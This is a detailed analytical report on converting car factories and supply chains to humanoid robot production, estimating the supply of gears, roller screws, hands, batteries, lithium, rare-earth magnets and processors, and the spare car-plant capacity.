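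Once every part has a reliable supplier, the main limit is the cost of making more parts. Price is then the best general measure, because it includes labour, machinery and materials throughout the supply chain. At $25,000 a robot, factories could make roughly one robot in place of each car. Counting motors is a useful check, because suppliers may not be able to increase production of every kind of joint quickly, even if the whole robot has a low price. For a robot with hands as complex as those of Optimus, half a robot per car may be more realistic at first.

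Mass is a more useful basis for comparison in a mature industry. After decades of competition and automation, a product's price may fall towards the cost of its materials and energy, which depends heavily on its weight. Todd had this stage in mind when he suggested an eventual cost of $1,000 to $2,000. But at $2,000, an 80 kg robot would cost $25 per kilogram, little more than a car does after a century of mass production. A robot would still contain many more motors and gears per kilogram than a car, so the exchange rate by mass is best treated as an upper limit.

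Simpler designs could raise the number of robots sooner than lower prices could. McKinsey advises makers to give their first robots only the joints and sensors needed for particular jobs, such as carrying boxes. Drew notes that many companies already fit simple pincers instead of five-fingered hands. If Tesla fitted pincers with one actuator each, Optimus would need 30 actuators instead of 78, and the same supply of motors would equip 2.6 times as many robots.

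## Which car plants and machines could make robot parts

Some of the car industry's plants could make robot parts after modest changes, while others could contribute almost nothing. A single exchange rate, such as one robot per car, doesn't account for this difference. Few car suppliers make the scarcest robot parts.

### What the parts of a robot cost

Actuators make up 40 to 60% of a humanoid's bill of materials, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. McKinsey has an interest in making the opportunity look large, because it sells advice to the suppliers it encourages to enter this market, but other estimates are similar. Roland Berger puts the share at about half with the hands included and 36% without them. RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025) gives more than 30% for well-equipped robots and more than 50% for some basic ones.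 Hyundai Mobis, which plans to sell actuators, puts them at about 60%, according to the Korean news site The Investor.

The gearbox accounts for 30 to 50% of an actuator's cost, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*. Gears would therefore be 12 to 30% of the cost of a robot's parts. The table lists McKinsey's cost shares beside the closest work the car industry already does.

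| Part of the robot | Share of parts cost | Closest work in the car industry |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Winding motors, making bearings and cutting transmission gears |
| Sensors and cameras | 10–20% | Cameras and lidar for driver assistance, but little for touch or force |
| Computing and control | 10–15% | Self-driving computers and electronic control units |
| Structure | 5–10% | Casting and machining housings |
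| Battery | 5–10% | Assembling battery packs |

### From the press shop to final assembly

Press shops, welding lines and paint shops fill much of a car plant but would be of little use for making robots. They make a large, thin steel shell, whereas a humanoid has a small frame of cast and machined parts under light covers. A 1,600-ton press could stamp brackets for robots, but so could a much smaller and cheaper one. The frame needs far fewer welds than the thousands in a car body, and coloured plastic covers need no paint bath. Even if these shops could make the robot's entire structure, they would supply at most a tenth of its parts by cost. The most useful equipment in a body shop is probably its robot arms, which engineers could reprogram to load machine tools.

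Giant casting machines are also poorly suited to forearm-sized parts, but suppliers that cast gearbox and motor housings on smaller machines are better placed to make them. According to *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026), a cost study by Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3, a robot's structure is expensive mainly because of complicated aluminium parts for joints such as knees and elbows, which should become cheaper at higher volumes. Engine plants have machine tools that bore and mill aluminium to tight tolerances, and carmakers will need fewer of these machines as electric cars replace petrol ones.

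Final assembly partly carries over to robots. Tesla removed its car line at Fremont but kept the workers, and skills such as fitting, testing and tracing defects apply to both cars and robots. Wiring production should be fairly easy to switch, because workers still assemble much of a car's wiring by hand. Battery-pack assembly should transfer too, since humanoids already use cell types developed for electric vehicles.

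Car suppliers also wind motors and make electronics in large numbers. McKinsey puts brushless motors, power electronics, standard bearings, cameras and battery cells in its lowest category of supply risk, because industries already make them at scale and they need only minor adaptation. XPeng's humanoid uses the same camera-based perception system as the company's P7+ car, according to the trade site All About Industries, and Tesla has adapted its self-driving computer for Optimus. Position and motion sensors need more work, because many existing versions are too slow or drift too much to keep a walking robot balanced.

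Car production does little to help make six-axis force sensors, which measure how hard a robot is pushing and twisting. Each sensor needs careful calibration, and McKinsey reports that only a few specialised companies supply them, with little automation.

### Shared components and different tolerances

Cars and humanoids largely share their basic components, such as motors, electronics and batteries, as one of Todd's readers argued. The reader also argued that they need roughly similar precision. But Bezold and colleagues found that parts borrowed from cars and factory automation, which helped companies build prototypes quickly, fall short in continuous use. These parts were designed for other conditions, while a robot's limbs must be light and withstand loads that constantly change direction. In Fraunhofer IPA's own tests, typical walking robots overheated, wasted energy and lost precision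 as their joints wore.

According to the same study, cheap motors and reducers are good enough for a demonstration, but parts that can do real work cost up to ten times as much. Some of the components that cars and robots appear to share are therefore different parts with the same name.

Car gearbox plants already work close to the precision that robots need, but body shops do not. The teeth of a transmission gear must be accurate to within roughly 5 to 15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and the smaller teeth of a robot's strain-wave gear to within a few micrometres. Body panels typically have to fit only to within about a millimetre.

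Robot gears also need much less slack than transmission gears, which have a small deliberate gap between the teeth to leave room for oil and for the metal to expand. If a gear of 30 mm radius in a robot's shoulder had a gap of 0.1 mm, a hand 600 mm away could wobble by 2 mm. A robot trying to insert a plug would miss with that much wobble, though a driver would hardly notice the same gap in a gearbox.

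### How manufacturers make strain-wave gears

A harmonic reducer, also called a strain-wave gear, has an oval plug inside a thin toothed cup. The plug bends the cup as it turns, so each part of the cup's wall flexes twice for every turn of the motor. At 2,000 turns a minute, each part flexes 240 million times in 1,000 hours of movement, so a small flaw in the steel can grow into a crack.

Manufacturers usually start with a steel forging and turn it on a lathe into a cup with a wall less than a millimetre thick. They harden the steel by heating and quickly cooling it, then reheat it gently, which makes it strong but still springy. A hobbing machine cuts the outer teeth with a rotating cutter shaped like a worm screw, while the cup turns in step with it. A gear shaper cuts the teeth inside the ring with short up-and-down strokes. The oval plug needs precise grinding and sits inside a ball bearing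 thin enough to flex with the cup.

Transmission plants also own lathes, furnaces, hobbing machines and gear shapers, but use them differently. They normally harden the surface of a finished gear by diffusing carbon into it, then grind off the distortion from the heat. A machine can grip a solid car gear firmly, but the same grip would squeeze a strain-wave cup out of round. To make the cups, a supplier would need new clamps, cutters and measuring equipment. McKinsey says buyers take a long time to approve a new source of these gears, so capacity grows more slowly than in electronics.

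Planetary reducers are much closer to existing car work, because a conventional automatic gearbox contains three or four sets of planetary gears. If a quarter of the 90 million vehicles made each year had such a gearbox, with three sets in each, the industry would make about 67 million sets a year, more than 20 times the world's output of precision planetary reducers. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid uses six of these reducers, so 67 million sets would equip about 11 million robots. Robot gears are smaller and take less time to cut, which could raise the number, but they must also have less slack, which could lower it.

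### How manufacturers make roller screws

Most planetary roller screws have small gear teeth at the ends of their rollers to keep the rollers parallel as they circle the central screw. If one thread on the screw, rollers or nut stands a few micrometres too high, it carries more load than the others and wears first.

A manufacturer first cuts rough threads in steel, then hardens the parts so that the threads can bear heavy contact loads. The heat distorts the parts slightly, so a grinding machine has to restore their exact shape with an abrasive wheel. The nut is the most difficult part to grind, because the wheel must fit inside it on a thin shaft that bends and vibrates. A common international grade of precision screw allows an error of at most 23 micrometres over 300 mm of travel, and a finer grade allows at most 12.

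Bezold and colleagues report that a shortage of high-precision grinding machines limits the expansion of screw production. Some car suppliers have related equipment because electric power steering and brakes often contain ball screws, in which balls roll between the screw and the nut. Ball screws have more suppliers than roller screws but carry less load for their size. McKinsey considers the supply of roller screws an even more serious risk than that of strain-wave gears, because few companies make them and customers have few substitutes.

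### World capacity for gears and screws

Estimates of the world's gear production are uncertain. The figures in the table are Denain and Rivière's, except for the lower count of strain-wave gears. That count comes from *Harmonic Drive, JP3608600008* (2026), an investors' note that quotes market research for 2024. The last column is calculated as if robot makers got the entire supply.

| Part | World output a year | Some of the makers | Humanoids it could equip |
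|---|---|---|---|
| Strain-wave gears | 2.4 to 12 million | Harmonic Drive Systems, Leaderdrive | 0.2 to 1 million |
| Planetary reducers | 3 million | Wittenstein, Neugart, Schaeffler | 0.5 million |
| Cycloidal reducers | 2 million | Nabtesco, Onvio, Bonsystems | 0.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws | No count available | Ewellix (part of Schaeffler), Leaderdrive | 1.5 million |

The lower count of strain-wave gears fits the makers' revenues better. The Chinese company Leaderdrive (绿的谐波 2026) had revenue of 571 million yuan in 2025, or about $80 million. Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO* gives it about 15% of the world market, which implies a market of about $530 million a year. At the higher count of 12 million gears, the average price would be only $44, while the market research behind the lower count gives an average of $224. This estimate is rough because Leaderdrive also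 sells other products.

However, the largest maker could produce more than 2.4 million gears a year on its own. Harmonic Drive's *Notice Regarding Investment to Increase Production Capacity at Ariake Plant* (2021) announced that one Japanese plant would be able to make 220,000 gears a month by August 2022, or 2.64 million a year. Both figures can be right if the plant ran well below capacity in 2024, but then the industry could have raised output without new factories.

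If the lower count is right, strain-wave gears are the tightest of these limits. Denain and Rivière assume 12 per robot, so 2.4 million gears a year would equip 200,000 humanoids. At the 2026 growth rate, the humanoid industry would reach that number in a little over a year, though makers could use other kinds of reducer in some joints.

Suppliers are adding capacity, but their orders for humanoid parts are still small. Harmonic Drive Systems expected 2.5 billion yen of humanoid orders in the year to March 2026, according to *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025), and thought they might double or triple the next year. Even if they tripled, they would fall short of the company's earlier target of 10 billion yen. Denain and Rivière expect world reducer output to double by 2028. Leaderdrive's revenue grew by 47% in 2025, and the company has also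 begun to make roller screws.

McKinsey describes a standoff in which suppliers won't build high-volume lines without large orders, while robot makers can't sell enough robots to place those orders until parts get cheaper. A determined carmaker could break this standoff. It could afford new gear factories, because the whole strain-wave gear market is worth about as much in a year as the car industry earns in two or three hours. The need for grinding machines, skilled staff and time to approve new parts would still slow the expansion.

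*Every Humanoid Robot Maker Announced a Factory. Nobody Announced Enough Actuators*, a blog post from Live in the Future, claims that robot makers will need more than 7 million precision actuators a year by 2028, but that the world can make fewer than 2 million. The post adds up production targets and rough guesses, and nearly half the demand comes from 120,000 robots that it assumes Tesla will make in 2028. It lists Harmonic Drive Systems' output as 200,000 to 300,000 units a year, but the company's own notice gives about that many a month for a single plant. Correcting this one figure would raise the supply to about 4 million. The claimed gap is therefore not reliable evidence of a shortage, though humanoid makers may still run short because other industries buy most of those gears.

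### Car suppliers that have entered the robot trade

Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and drive parts, has moved faster than most car suppliers. It makes strain-wave actuators for the British robot company Humanoid, using winding, circuit-board assembly, machining and testing, according to its announcement of the partnership. At the 2026 CES trade show, it introduced another actuator, which Bearing News' *Schaeffler Presents Innovative Planetary Gear Actuator for Humanoid Robots* describes as combining a motor, a two-stage planetary gearbox, a position sensor and a controller in one unit.

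Schaeffler opened a factory for robot joints in Taicang, China, in October 2026 (Monika, 2026, *Schaeffler opens Taicang factory integrating humanoid robot production and training*, Gasgoo). Six humanoids work on its assembly line, where their jobs include moving materials, sorting parts, pressing them together and inspecting them. Schaeffler's humanoid orders to date total €400 million, according to the same article. If body actuators cost $4,000 per robot, as Roland Berger forecasts for 2035, orders of that value would equip somewhat more than 100,000 robots. At today's higher prices, they would equip far fewer.

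Schaeffler is one of the companies keenest to make robot parts, but they are still a sideline for a business that sells more than €20 billion of products a year. McKinsey describes a large car supplier, evidently Schaeffler, that expects up to 10% of its sales in 2035 to come from new fields, including humanoids.

Hyundai Mobis plans an American plant to make 350,000 actuators a year from 2028, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants*. That is about 12 for each of the 30,000 robots Hyundai intends to build a year. A typical humanoid has 25 to 35 actuators in its body alone, so the plant could fully equip only 10,000 to 14,000 robots a year. Mobis may intend to make only the actuators for the larger joints, or Hyundai may need a second supplier.

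Bosch will start smaller, building several hundred robots for Humanoid at its plant in Bühl, in the Black Forest, from summer 2027, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Ab August 2027* (2026). All About Industries' *Bosch Plans to Build Humanoid Robots Starting Next Year* reports that Bosch is considering putting its own motors, actuators and sensors in them, and that Schaeffler should be among the first customers. Bosch says it is also helping American and Chinese robot companies turn prototypes into products.

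These projects are good evidence that car suppliers can learn to make robot joints. They are weaker evidence on whether car plants can be converted, because Schaeffler and Mobis are adding robot plants without giving up any of their car business.

### Why hands are the main bottleneck

The most sophisticated robot hands have about 24 degrees of freedom and easily cost more than $70,000, according to Bezold and colleagues. That is at least 50 times Roland Berger's $1,400 estimate for the hands of an advanced robot in 2035. Part of the difference arises because Bezold and colleagues use shop prices, which include the maker's overheads and profit, for complete hands made in small numbers. Mass production should cut those prices sharply.

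Durability is harder to improve by making more hands. A motor strong enough to grip a tool rarely fits inside a finger, so many designers put the motors in the forearm and connect them to the fingertips with tendons. Pulling a tendon bends the finger, and a spring or a second tendon straightens it. Each tendon runs over several small pulleys or through narrow guides, where it rubs every time the finger moves. A hand that grips something every ten seconds around the clock closes more than three million times a year. The tendons also stretch, so the finger's movements gradually become less accurate.

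Fraunhofer IPA calls flexible hands the biggest hardware bottleneck because they are expensive and have poor durability and limited dexterity, and improving one of these tends to worsen another. Its study found that cheaper hands usually wear out too soon for industrial work. Extra joints would improve dexterity but add cables, bearings and motors that can fail. The hands on Tesla's Optimus also break.

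Touch sensors have similar drawbacks. One common type measures how far a soft layer compresses. It can detect very light contact, but humidity and wear make its readings less accurate. Another type, which measures changes in electrical resistance, is cheap and robust but imprecise at low forces. Sensors with a soft gel surface show in detail what the finger is touching, but they are bulky and the gel wears away.

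Car factories could contribute little to making finger joints. These joints often use coreless motors, which have no iron inside their windings and can start and stop very quickly. The windings are complicated to make, and the suppliers that Bezold and colleagues list are specialists in small precision motors. Denain and Rivière warn that existing gear factories may not be able to make enough finger reducers, because these are much smaller than the reducers for other joints.

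### Designing robots to suit existing machines

Robot makers can avoid some of these shortages by changing the design. The best example so far is from Schaeffler, which has developed a strain-wave gear that it presses into shape rather than machining it, the usual method, according to The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026). Pressing forms the teeth in seconds instead of minutes. Schaeffler says the method cuts cost by more than 25% and material use by more than 75%, and that the gears match machined ones in torque and efficiency.

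The method came from the car industry, where Schaeffler has supplied more than two million formed strain-wave gears over the past ten years. That averages 200,000 a year, enough for about 17,000 robots with 12 gears each. Schaeffler has finished validating the robot version and plans to mass-produce it in 2027. The published comparison does not cover accuracy or working life, which matter more in a robot's arm than in many car parts. If the gears prove good enough, forming would remove much of the need for scarce gear-cutting capacity.

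Another car-industry company, the Japanese piston-ring maker NPR-Riken, may help to make gears without cutting metal. It and Harmonic Drive Systems agreed in September 2026 to develop a resin strain-wave gear, according to a list of company filings from Daiwa Investor Relations. Resin gears would probably suit light joints better than hips and knees.

Figure, an American robot company, is making its robots simpler to produce. Its patents describe 42 actuators built from only seven basic designs, according to evidenceengineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*. A million such robots would need an average of six million actuators of each design, and car suppliers are used to such long production runs. The design in another patent leaves out the motor that bends the trunk forward and uses the hips instead. Figure also holds seven patents on cycloidal reducers, which McKinsey considers easier to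 produce in volume than strain-wave gears, although existing factories make fewer of them.

Many robots already avoid strain-wave gears in their strongest joints by pairing a large, flat motor with a simple planetary reducer. The motor provides more of the torque, so the gears can have a lower ratio and are closer to what transmission plants can already make. However, the joint has more slack and moves less accurately. Using a ball screw instead of a roller screw, or a simple gripper instead of a hand, involves a similar compromise. Denain and Rivière point out that Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, so better software may make up for some of the hardware's limitations.

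## Batteries, magnets and chips for a billion robots

A carmaker that learned to make the gears and hands would still have to buy battery cells, magnets and processors. Making a million robots a year would hardly affect the world supply of any of these. A billion robots would take less lithium than the world mined in 2025, but about one and a half times the world's yearly output of battery cells and more than ten times its yearly output of the main magnet metals.

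The table compares the yearly need with world supply, using 2025 figures for batteries and lithium and 2024 figures for the magnet metals.

| Input | One robot | 1 million robots | 100 million robots | 1 billion robots | World supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery cells | 2.3 kWh | 2.3 GWh | 230 GWh | 2,300 GWh | 1,500 GWh |
| Lithium | 0.23 kg | 230 t | 23,000 t | 230,000 t | 290,000 t |
| Neodymium and praseodymium | 0.92 kg | 920 t | 92,000 t | 920,000 t | 87,000 t |
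| Dysprosium, or terbium of equal effect | 57 g | 57 t | 5,700 t | 57,000 t | 4,700 t |
| AI processors | 1 | 1 million | 100 million | 1 billion | No comparable count |

### Battery cells

The 2.3 kWh pack is the size Tesla described for an early Optimus. At the 0.3 kW power draw Todd used, it lasts 7.7 hours, near the top of the range for current humanoids. A billion packs would hold 2.3 billion kWh, or 2.3 terawatt-hours (TWh). World battery demand grew by more than 35% in 2025 and passed 1.5 TWh, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*.

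A million robots would need very little by comparison. Tesla installed 13.5 GWh of grid batteries in the second quarter of 2026, enough cells for 5.9 million robots.

Ending car production would free a large supply of batteries. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that electric vehicles used 1.2 TWh of batteries in 2025. That is enough for 520 million robots, or more than five for every vehicle the world makes. Nearly all the cells would come from the just under 22 million electric cars the IEA counted, because petrol cars use hardly any.

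Battery factories also have spare capacity. Their combined stated capacity exceeded 4 TWh by the end of 2025, and the unused part alone could in theory supply a billion robots. Much of that unused part is not ready to run at full output, because most plants take more than five years to approach their stated capacity, according to the IEA. Over 80% of the capacity is in China.

Robots could also need twice as many battery cells. A robot working around the clock would use 7.2 kWh a day, or three full charges, and would need a second pack to keep working while the first charged. Meeting the industry's goal of 16 hours on one charge would also roughly double the number of cells.

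### The claim about lithium

Todd told his LessWrong readers that he had seen a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's lithium production. He gave no working for it. The calculation is short:

2.3 kWh × 0.1 kg of lithium per kWh = 0.23 kg per robot

0.23 kg × 1 billion robots = 230,000 tonnes a year

The world mined about 290,000 tonnes of lithium in 2025, according to *Lithium*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) fact sheet (Jaskula, 2026). A billion robots would need 79% of that year's output, so the claim is too high by a factor of about 13.

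The figure of 0.1 kg per kWh is reasonable for the lithium inside a cell. Each lithium atom carries one unit of charge, so at the usual 3.2 to 3.7 volts a cell needs at least 0.07 to 0.08 kg per kWh, and real cells need somewhat more. Jaskula estimates that the world used 263,000 tonnes of lithium in 2025 and that 88% went into batteries. Dividing the lithium used in batteries by the IEA's total battery output of 1.5 TWh gives a higher figure, 0.15 kg per kWh. The difference probably comes from processing losses, growing stocks and small batteries that the IEA's total may leave out. At the higher figure, a billion robots would need about 350,000 tonnes, or 1.2 times world lithium output.

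For the claim to be right, each robot would need 2.9 kg of lithium and a battery of 19 to 29 kWh, about the size of a plug-in hybrid car's. At a typical 0.25 kWh per kilogram, the cells alone would weigh 76 to 116 kg, at least as much as a whole humanoid.

The claim may have started as an estimate for ten billion robots. Index.vn's *NdFeB magnets could become a bottleneck in mass production of humanoid robots* reports an estimate by the research firm Adamas Intelligence that lithium output would have to grow fourteenfold and magnet output 186-fold. The article applies these figures to "hundreds of millions of robots per year", but Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* gives the 186-fold figure for a total of ten billion robots. If the lithium figure is also for ten billion, one billion would need 1.4 times world lithium output, close to the result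 above.

Building 100 million robots a year would take only 8% to 12% of 2025 lithium output. Todd wondered whether lithium might become a bottleneck above that rate, but production rose by 68,000 tonnes in 2025, and that increase would be enough for 190 to 300 million robots.

Robot makers could also outbid carmakers for lithium. The lithium carbonate for one robot would cost about $13 at the Chinese price Jaskula gives for November 2025. If the price rose tenfold, a robot would cost about $110 more, but an electric car with a 60 kWh battery would cost about $3,000 more. Reserves of 37 million tonnes would last more than a century if they were used only to build a billion robots a year. A sudden surge in demand could still cause a shortage for a few years, because specialist lithium companies cut their investment by about 40% in 2025, according to the IEA.

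### Magnets

Most robot motors contain neodymium-iron-boron magnets, which provide a lot of torque for their size. Neodymium and praseodymium make the magnets strong, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep them strong when hot. All four are rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals that are hard to separate.

In *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, Alden finds published estimates of 2 to 4.5 kg of magnets per robot. Argus Media, which reports commodity prices, cites 3.5 to 4 kg. Robot makers don't disclose the grade of their magnets, so Alden assumes two middle grades of heat resistance and takes their composition from a US Department of Energy table. He halves the dysprosium because manufacturers can now concentrate it at the edges of the magnet's crystal grains, where it is most effective. This gives 0.57 to 1.3 kg of neodymium and praseodymium and 35 to 79 g of dysprosium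 per robot. Magnets one grade higher or lower would change the dysprosium figure by up to half.

At Alden's central figure of 0.92 kg per robot, building a billion robots a year would take 920,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium. That is 10.6 times the roughly 87,000 tonnes that companies sold in 2024, or 7 to 15 times across Alden's range. It is also 2.7 times the total weight of all rare earths mined in 2025. *Rare Earths*, another USGS fact sheet (Johnston, 2026), puts that total at 390,000 tonnes of oxide. The Adamas Intelligence estimate implies a higher ratio, nearly 19 times world magnet output, probably because Adamas assumes more magnet per robot and compares the need with finished magnets only.

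Ending car production would free relatively few magnets for robots. Alden calculates that electric vehicles used 30,100 tonnes of magnets in 2025, enough for 9 million robots at 3.25 kg each, the middle of his range. The IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* implies more magnets per car. It estimates that China's 57,000 tonnes of magnet exports in 2025 would be enough for 20 million electric cars or 61 million conventional ones. At those rates, all the vehicles made in a year would contain about 132,000 tonnes, enough for 41 million robots. But the same report gives a figure of only a few hundred grams for a conventional car, which would lower the total considerably.

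A car contains 0.1 to 0.4 times as much magnet material as a robot. The price comparison for 2035 gave about one robot per car, but making 90 million robots a year would use nearly all the neodymium and praseodymium now sold, leaving almost none for wind turbines, industrial motors and electronics.

Money should not be the main obstacle to producing more. The neodymium and praseodymium in one robot would cost about $74 at the 2025 price in Johnston's sheet, so buyers could afford a much higher price. Time is a bigger obstacle. Demand for magnet rare earths has doubled since 2015, according to the IEA, and at that pace a tenfold increase would take about three decades. New mines outside China take about eight years on average to develop. They also produce large amounts of cerium and lanthanum, which sell for little, so a mine's revenue depends heavily on a few of its metals.

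The leading producers plan only modest growth. Analysts expect China Northern Rare Earth, the largest, to grow from 95,000 tonnes of oxide in 2025 to 103,000 in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). They expect Australia's Lynas to grow from 12,000 to 16,000 tonnes, and America's MP Materials to fall from 51,000 to 48,000.

Recycling would help only once many robots had worn out, so it could not supply the magnet metal for the first few billion. If each robot lasted three years and production stayed at a billion a year, recycling would eventually supply almost all the magnet metal that new robots needed.

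### China's export controls and Optimus

China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and made 94% of its sintered magnets, the strong kind used in vehicle motors, according to the IEA. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some carmakers outside China had to close production lines temporarily.

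The controls affected Optimus almost at once. Adamas Intelligence's *Musk on rare earth export restrictions* (2025) reports that Musk told investors that month that the robot's arm actuators use permanent magnets and that the "magnet issue" had affected it. Tesla needed a licence, and China wanted an assurance that the magnets were not for military use. According to Fortune, Musk said the arm motors needed these magnets to fit into a small space without overheating.

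The licence held Tesla up, rather than a shortage of magnets. Even making 25,000 robots a year, the top of the estimated range for August 2026, would use about 81 tonnes of magnets, or 0.14% of China's 2025 magnet exports. Tesla was also having trouble with the robots' hands, so the controls do not fully explain why it missed its 2025 production target.

At Tesla's planned volumes, the quantity of magnets would matter too. A million robots a year at Fremont would use about 3,250 tonnes of magnets, 6% of China's 2025 exports. Ten million a year in Texas would use 57% of those exports. Alden estimates that the main refiners outside China produce 7,800 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium a year, enough for 8 or 9 million robots if nobody else bought any. Outside China, magnet-making is an even tighter limit, and the IEA considers it the main bottleneck.

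China announced much wider controls in October 2025, adding five more rare earths and covering goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The five included holmium, which magnet makers had started using in place of the metals restricted in April. China suspended these controls that November for a year. On November 9, 2026, AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China had extended the suspension by two months. It now runs to January 10, 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

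Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April 2025 licensing rules have stayed in force. Johnston reports that China has begun to give some exporters general licences, which should shorten delays. But a robot line needs a steady supply, and exports still vary sharply from month to month, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*.

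### Chips and Terafab

Musk says Optimus needs Terafab, a joint chip plant project of Tesla and SpaceX. He told investors in July 2026 that without it, "we simply won't have enough AI chips". Tesla would have to secure processors, memory and packaging, the step that connects finished chips to each other and to the circuit board. It has ordered equipment for a smaller development plant in Austin, which would make and package processors and memory in one building so that engineers could test new designs quickly.

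Terafab will not help soon, because it is targeting volume chip production in 2028, a schedule Musk himself called "very aggressive", according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). Until then Tesla must buy its chips. Chen (2026), in *Tesla names TSMC, Samsung, Micron as key partners for Optimus robot scale-up*, reports that Musk has named those three companies as critical partners.

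Musk's warning is more convincing for the Texas plant than for Fremont. Tesla already builds about 1.8 million cars a year, each with the kind of self-driving computer it has adapted for Optimus. A million robots at Fremont would add a little over half to that demand, while ten million in Texas would need more than five times as many computers as the cars do. Musk also has a reason to stress the shortage, because he is asking investors to support an expensive plant.

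McKinsey sees less risk of a shortage. It argues that the components are available and that the difficulty is combining processors, motor controllers and safety systems into one certified unit. Most robot makers now use ready-made modules, usually from Nvidia. McKinsey's view is fair for an industry making tens of thousands of robots, but it does not show whether chipmakers could supply enough chips for tens of millions while also meeting demand from data centres.

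The chip industry could make a billion robot processors a year. It already supplies chips for more than a billion smartphones annually, although robot processors may be larger and need more memory. Terafab's eventual goal is a terawatt of computing power a year. If each robot's computer drew 100 watts, a billion of them would draw 0.1 terawatts, a tenth of that goal.

Closing car factories would free few suitable processors, because most car chips do simple jobs such as controlling windows or brakes. Even if one vehicle in four had a powerful self-driving computer, ending vehicle production would free only about 24 million of these computers a year.

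### Ways to need less

Substitution could help most with magnets. Alden thinks motors with ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, could work in most joints, although they are about 30% heavier for the same torque. They are too bulky for fingers, but hands contain only a modest share of a robot's magnets. Motors without permanent magnets are less suitable for robots because they need a constant current to hold a joint still, which drains the battery and creates heat. They work better in cars, and using them there could free magnets for robots.

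Higher gearing also saves magnets, since it lets a smaller motor do the same work. In Alden's range, robots with strain-wave gears need about 2 kg of magnets each, while those with large motors and little gearing need about 4.5 kg. If a billion highly geared robots also used ferrite for four-fifths of their magnets, they would need about 114,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium a year, or 1.3 times world supply. Such robots would be heavier and need more precision gears. Alden argues that these gears do not limit Western robot makers. But if Denain and Rivière's estimates of gear supply are right, higher gearing would cause a gear shortage sooner than the magnet shortage it would avoid.

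After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and manufacturers cut the country's demand for rare earths by 30%, according to the IEA. A robot industry growing a thousandfold would need to cut its use per robot by much more.

Battery demand is easier to reduce. A robot that stays at one workstation can run from a cable and carry a small backup battery. If each backup battery lasted one hour, a billion robots would need 0.3 TWh of cells, a fifth of 2025 demand. Sodium-ion batteries use no lithium, but they store less energy for their weight, which matters more in a walking robot than in one that rolls.

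Some of the computing could move to shared processors in data centres, which other robots could use while one charged. Each robot would still need its own computer for balance, because a wireless network could delay the corrections that keep it upright. This division would allow simpler processors on board but add to the demand for data-centre chips. Tesla plans a similar division for Digital Optimus, software that operates a computer screen. SpaceX's large AI model, Grok, would set the tasks, and a cheap Tesla computer would carry them out.

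### Which input runs short first

| Input | Robots a year from the whole world supply | Robots a year from what vehicles now use |
|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium and terbium | 82 million | 26 million, from electric vehicles |
| Neodymium and praseodymium | 95 million | 9 to 41 million |
| Battery cells | 650 million | 520 million |
| Lithium | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 520 million |
| AI processors | Unknown | Up to about 24 million |

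Magnets containing dysprosium or terbium already constrain robot makers outside China, because a delayed licence can stop even a small production line. Processors could become the next constraint, perhaps around 2028, if Tesla tries to make several million robots a year before Terafab is ready. That date is uncertain because it depends on how many chips data centres buy.

A worldwide shortage of magnet metals would come later. At ten million robots a year, humanoids would take 11% of the neodymium and praseodymium and 12% of the dysprosium and terbium, enough to push up prices for other buyers. Output would reach that level around 2030 if it kept doubling every six months from 55,000 in 2026, or around 2034 if it doubled once a year. Precision gears would run short well before then unless suppliers expanded quickly.

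Battery cells would become a serious limit only at several hundred million robots a year, and lithium would probably follow. Both industries have recently grown by about 30% a year, fast enough to nearly quadruple output in five years. Production of magnet metals would have to increase more and has grown much more slowly, so these are the materials most likely to keep robot output below a billion.

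## How much car capacity could be spared, and how fast

Carmakers have far more factory capacity than they use. They could switch some of it to making robots without making fewer cars, which partly answers the objection that people would still want cars. How soon they could switch depends mostly on how long new machinery takes to arrive and how much of the work AI could speed up.

### Idle plants

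*Europe's Automotive Overcapacity Imperative* (Waas, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the consulting firm BCG, estimates that the world's car plants ran at 54% of their maximum capacity in 2025. Carmakers aim for about 80%, which leaves room for maintenance, new models and disruptions. At 80%, the same plants would have made 40 million more vehicles.

| Region | Vehicles made in 2025 | Share of maximum capacity used | Extra vehicles at 80% use |
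|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 14 million | 59% | 5 million |
| Americas | 18 million | 60% | 6 million |
| Asia | 54 million | 52% | 29 million |
| Total | 86 million | 54% | 40 million |

These figures leave out Russia, Turkey and the smallest plants, so the total is below the 93.1 million light vehicles that Automotive Logistics' *Production and sales forecasts* gives for 2025.

Carmakers could free whole plants by moving their production to others and running those at 80% of capacity. About a third of the world's capacity (1 − 54/80), or roughly 190 plants of the average European size, could then switch to making robots without cutting car output. Europe could free 24 of its roughly 90 plants. Waas and colleagues put the European surplus at more than 35 plants because they divide the surplus capacity by the 150,000 vehicles an average plant makes now. But if 35 plants closed, the other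 55 would have to run at about 97% of capacity to maintain current output.

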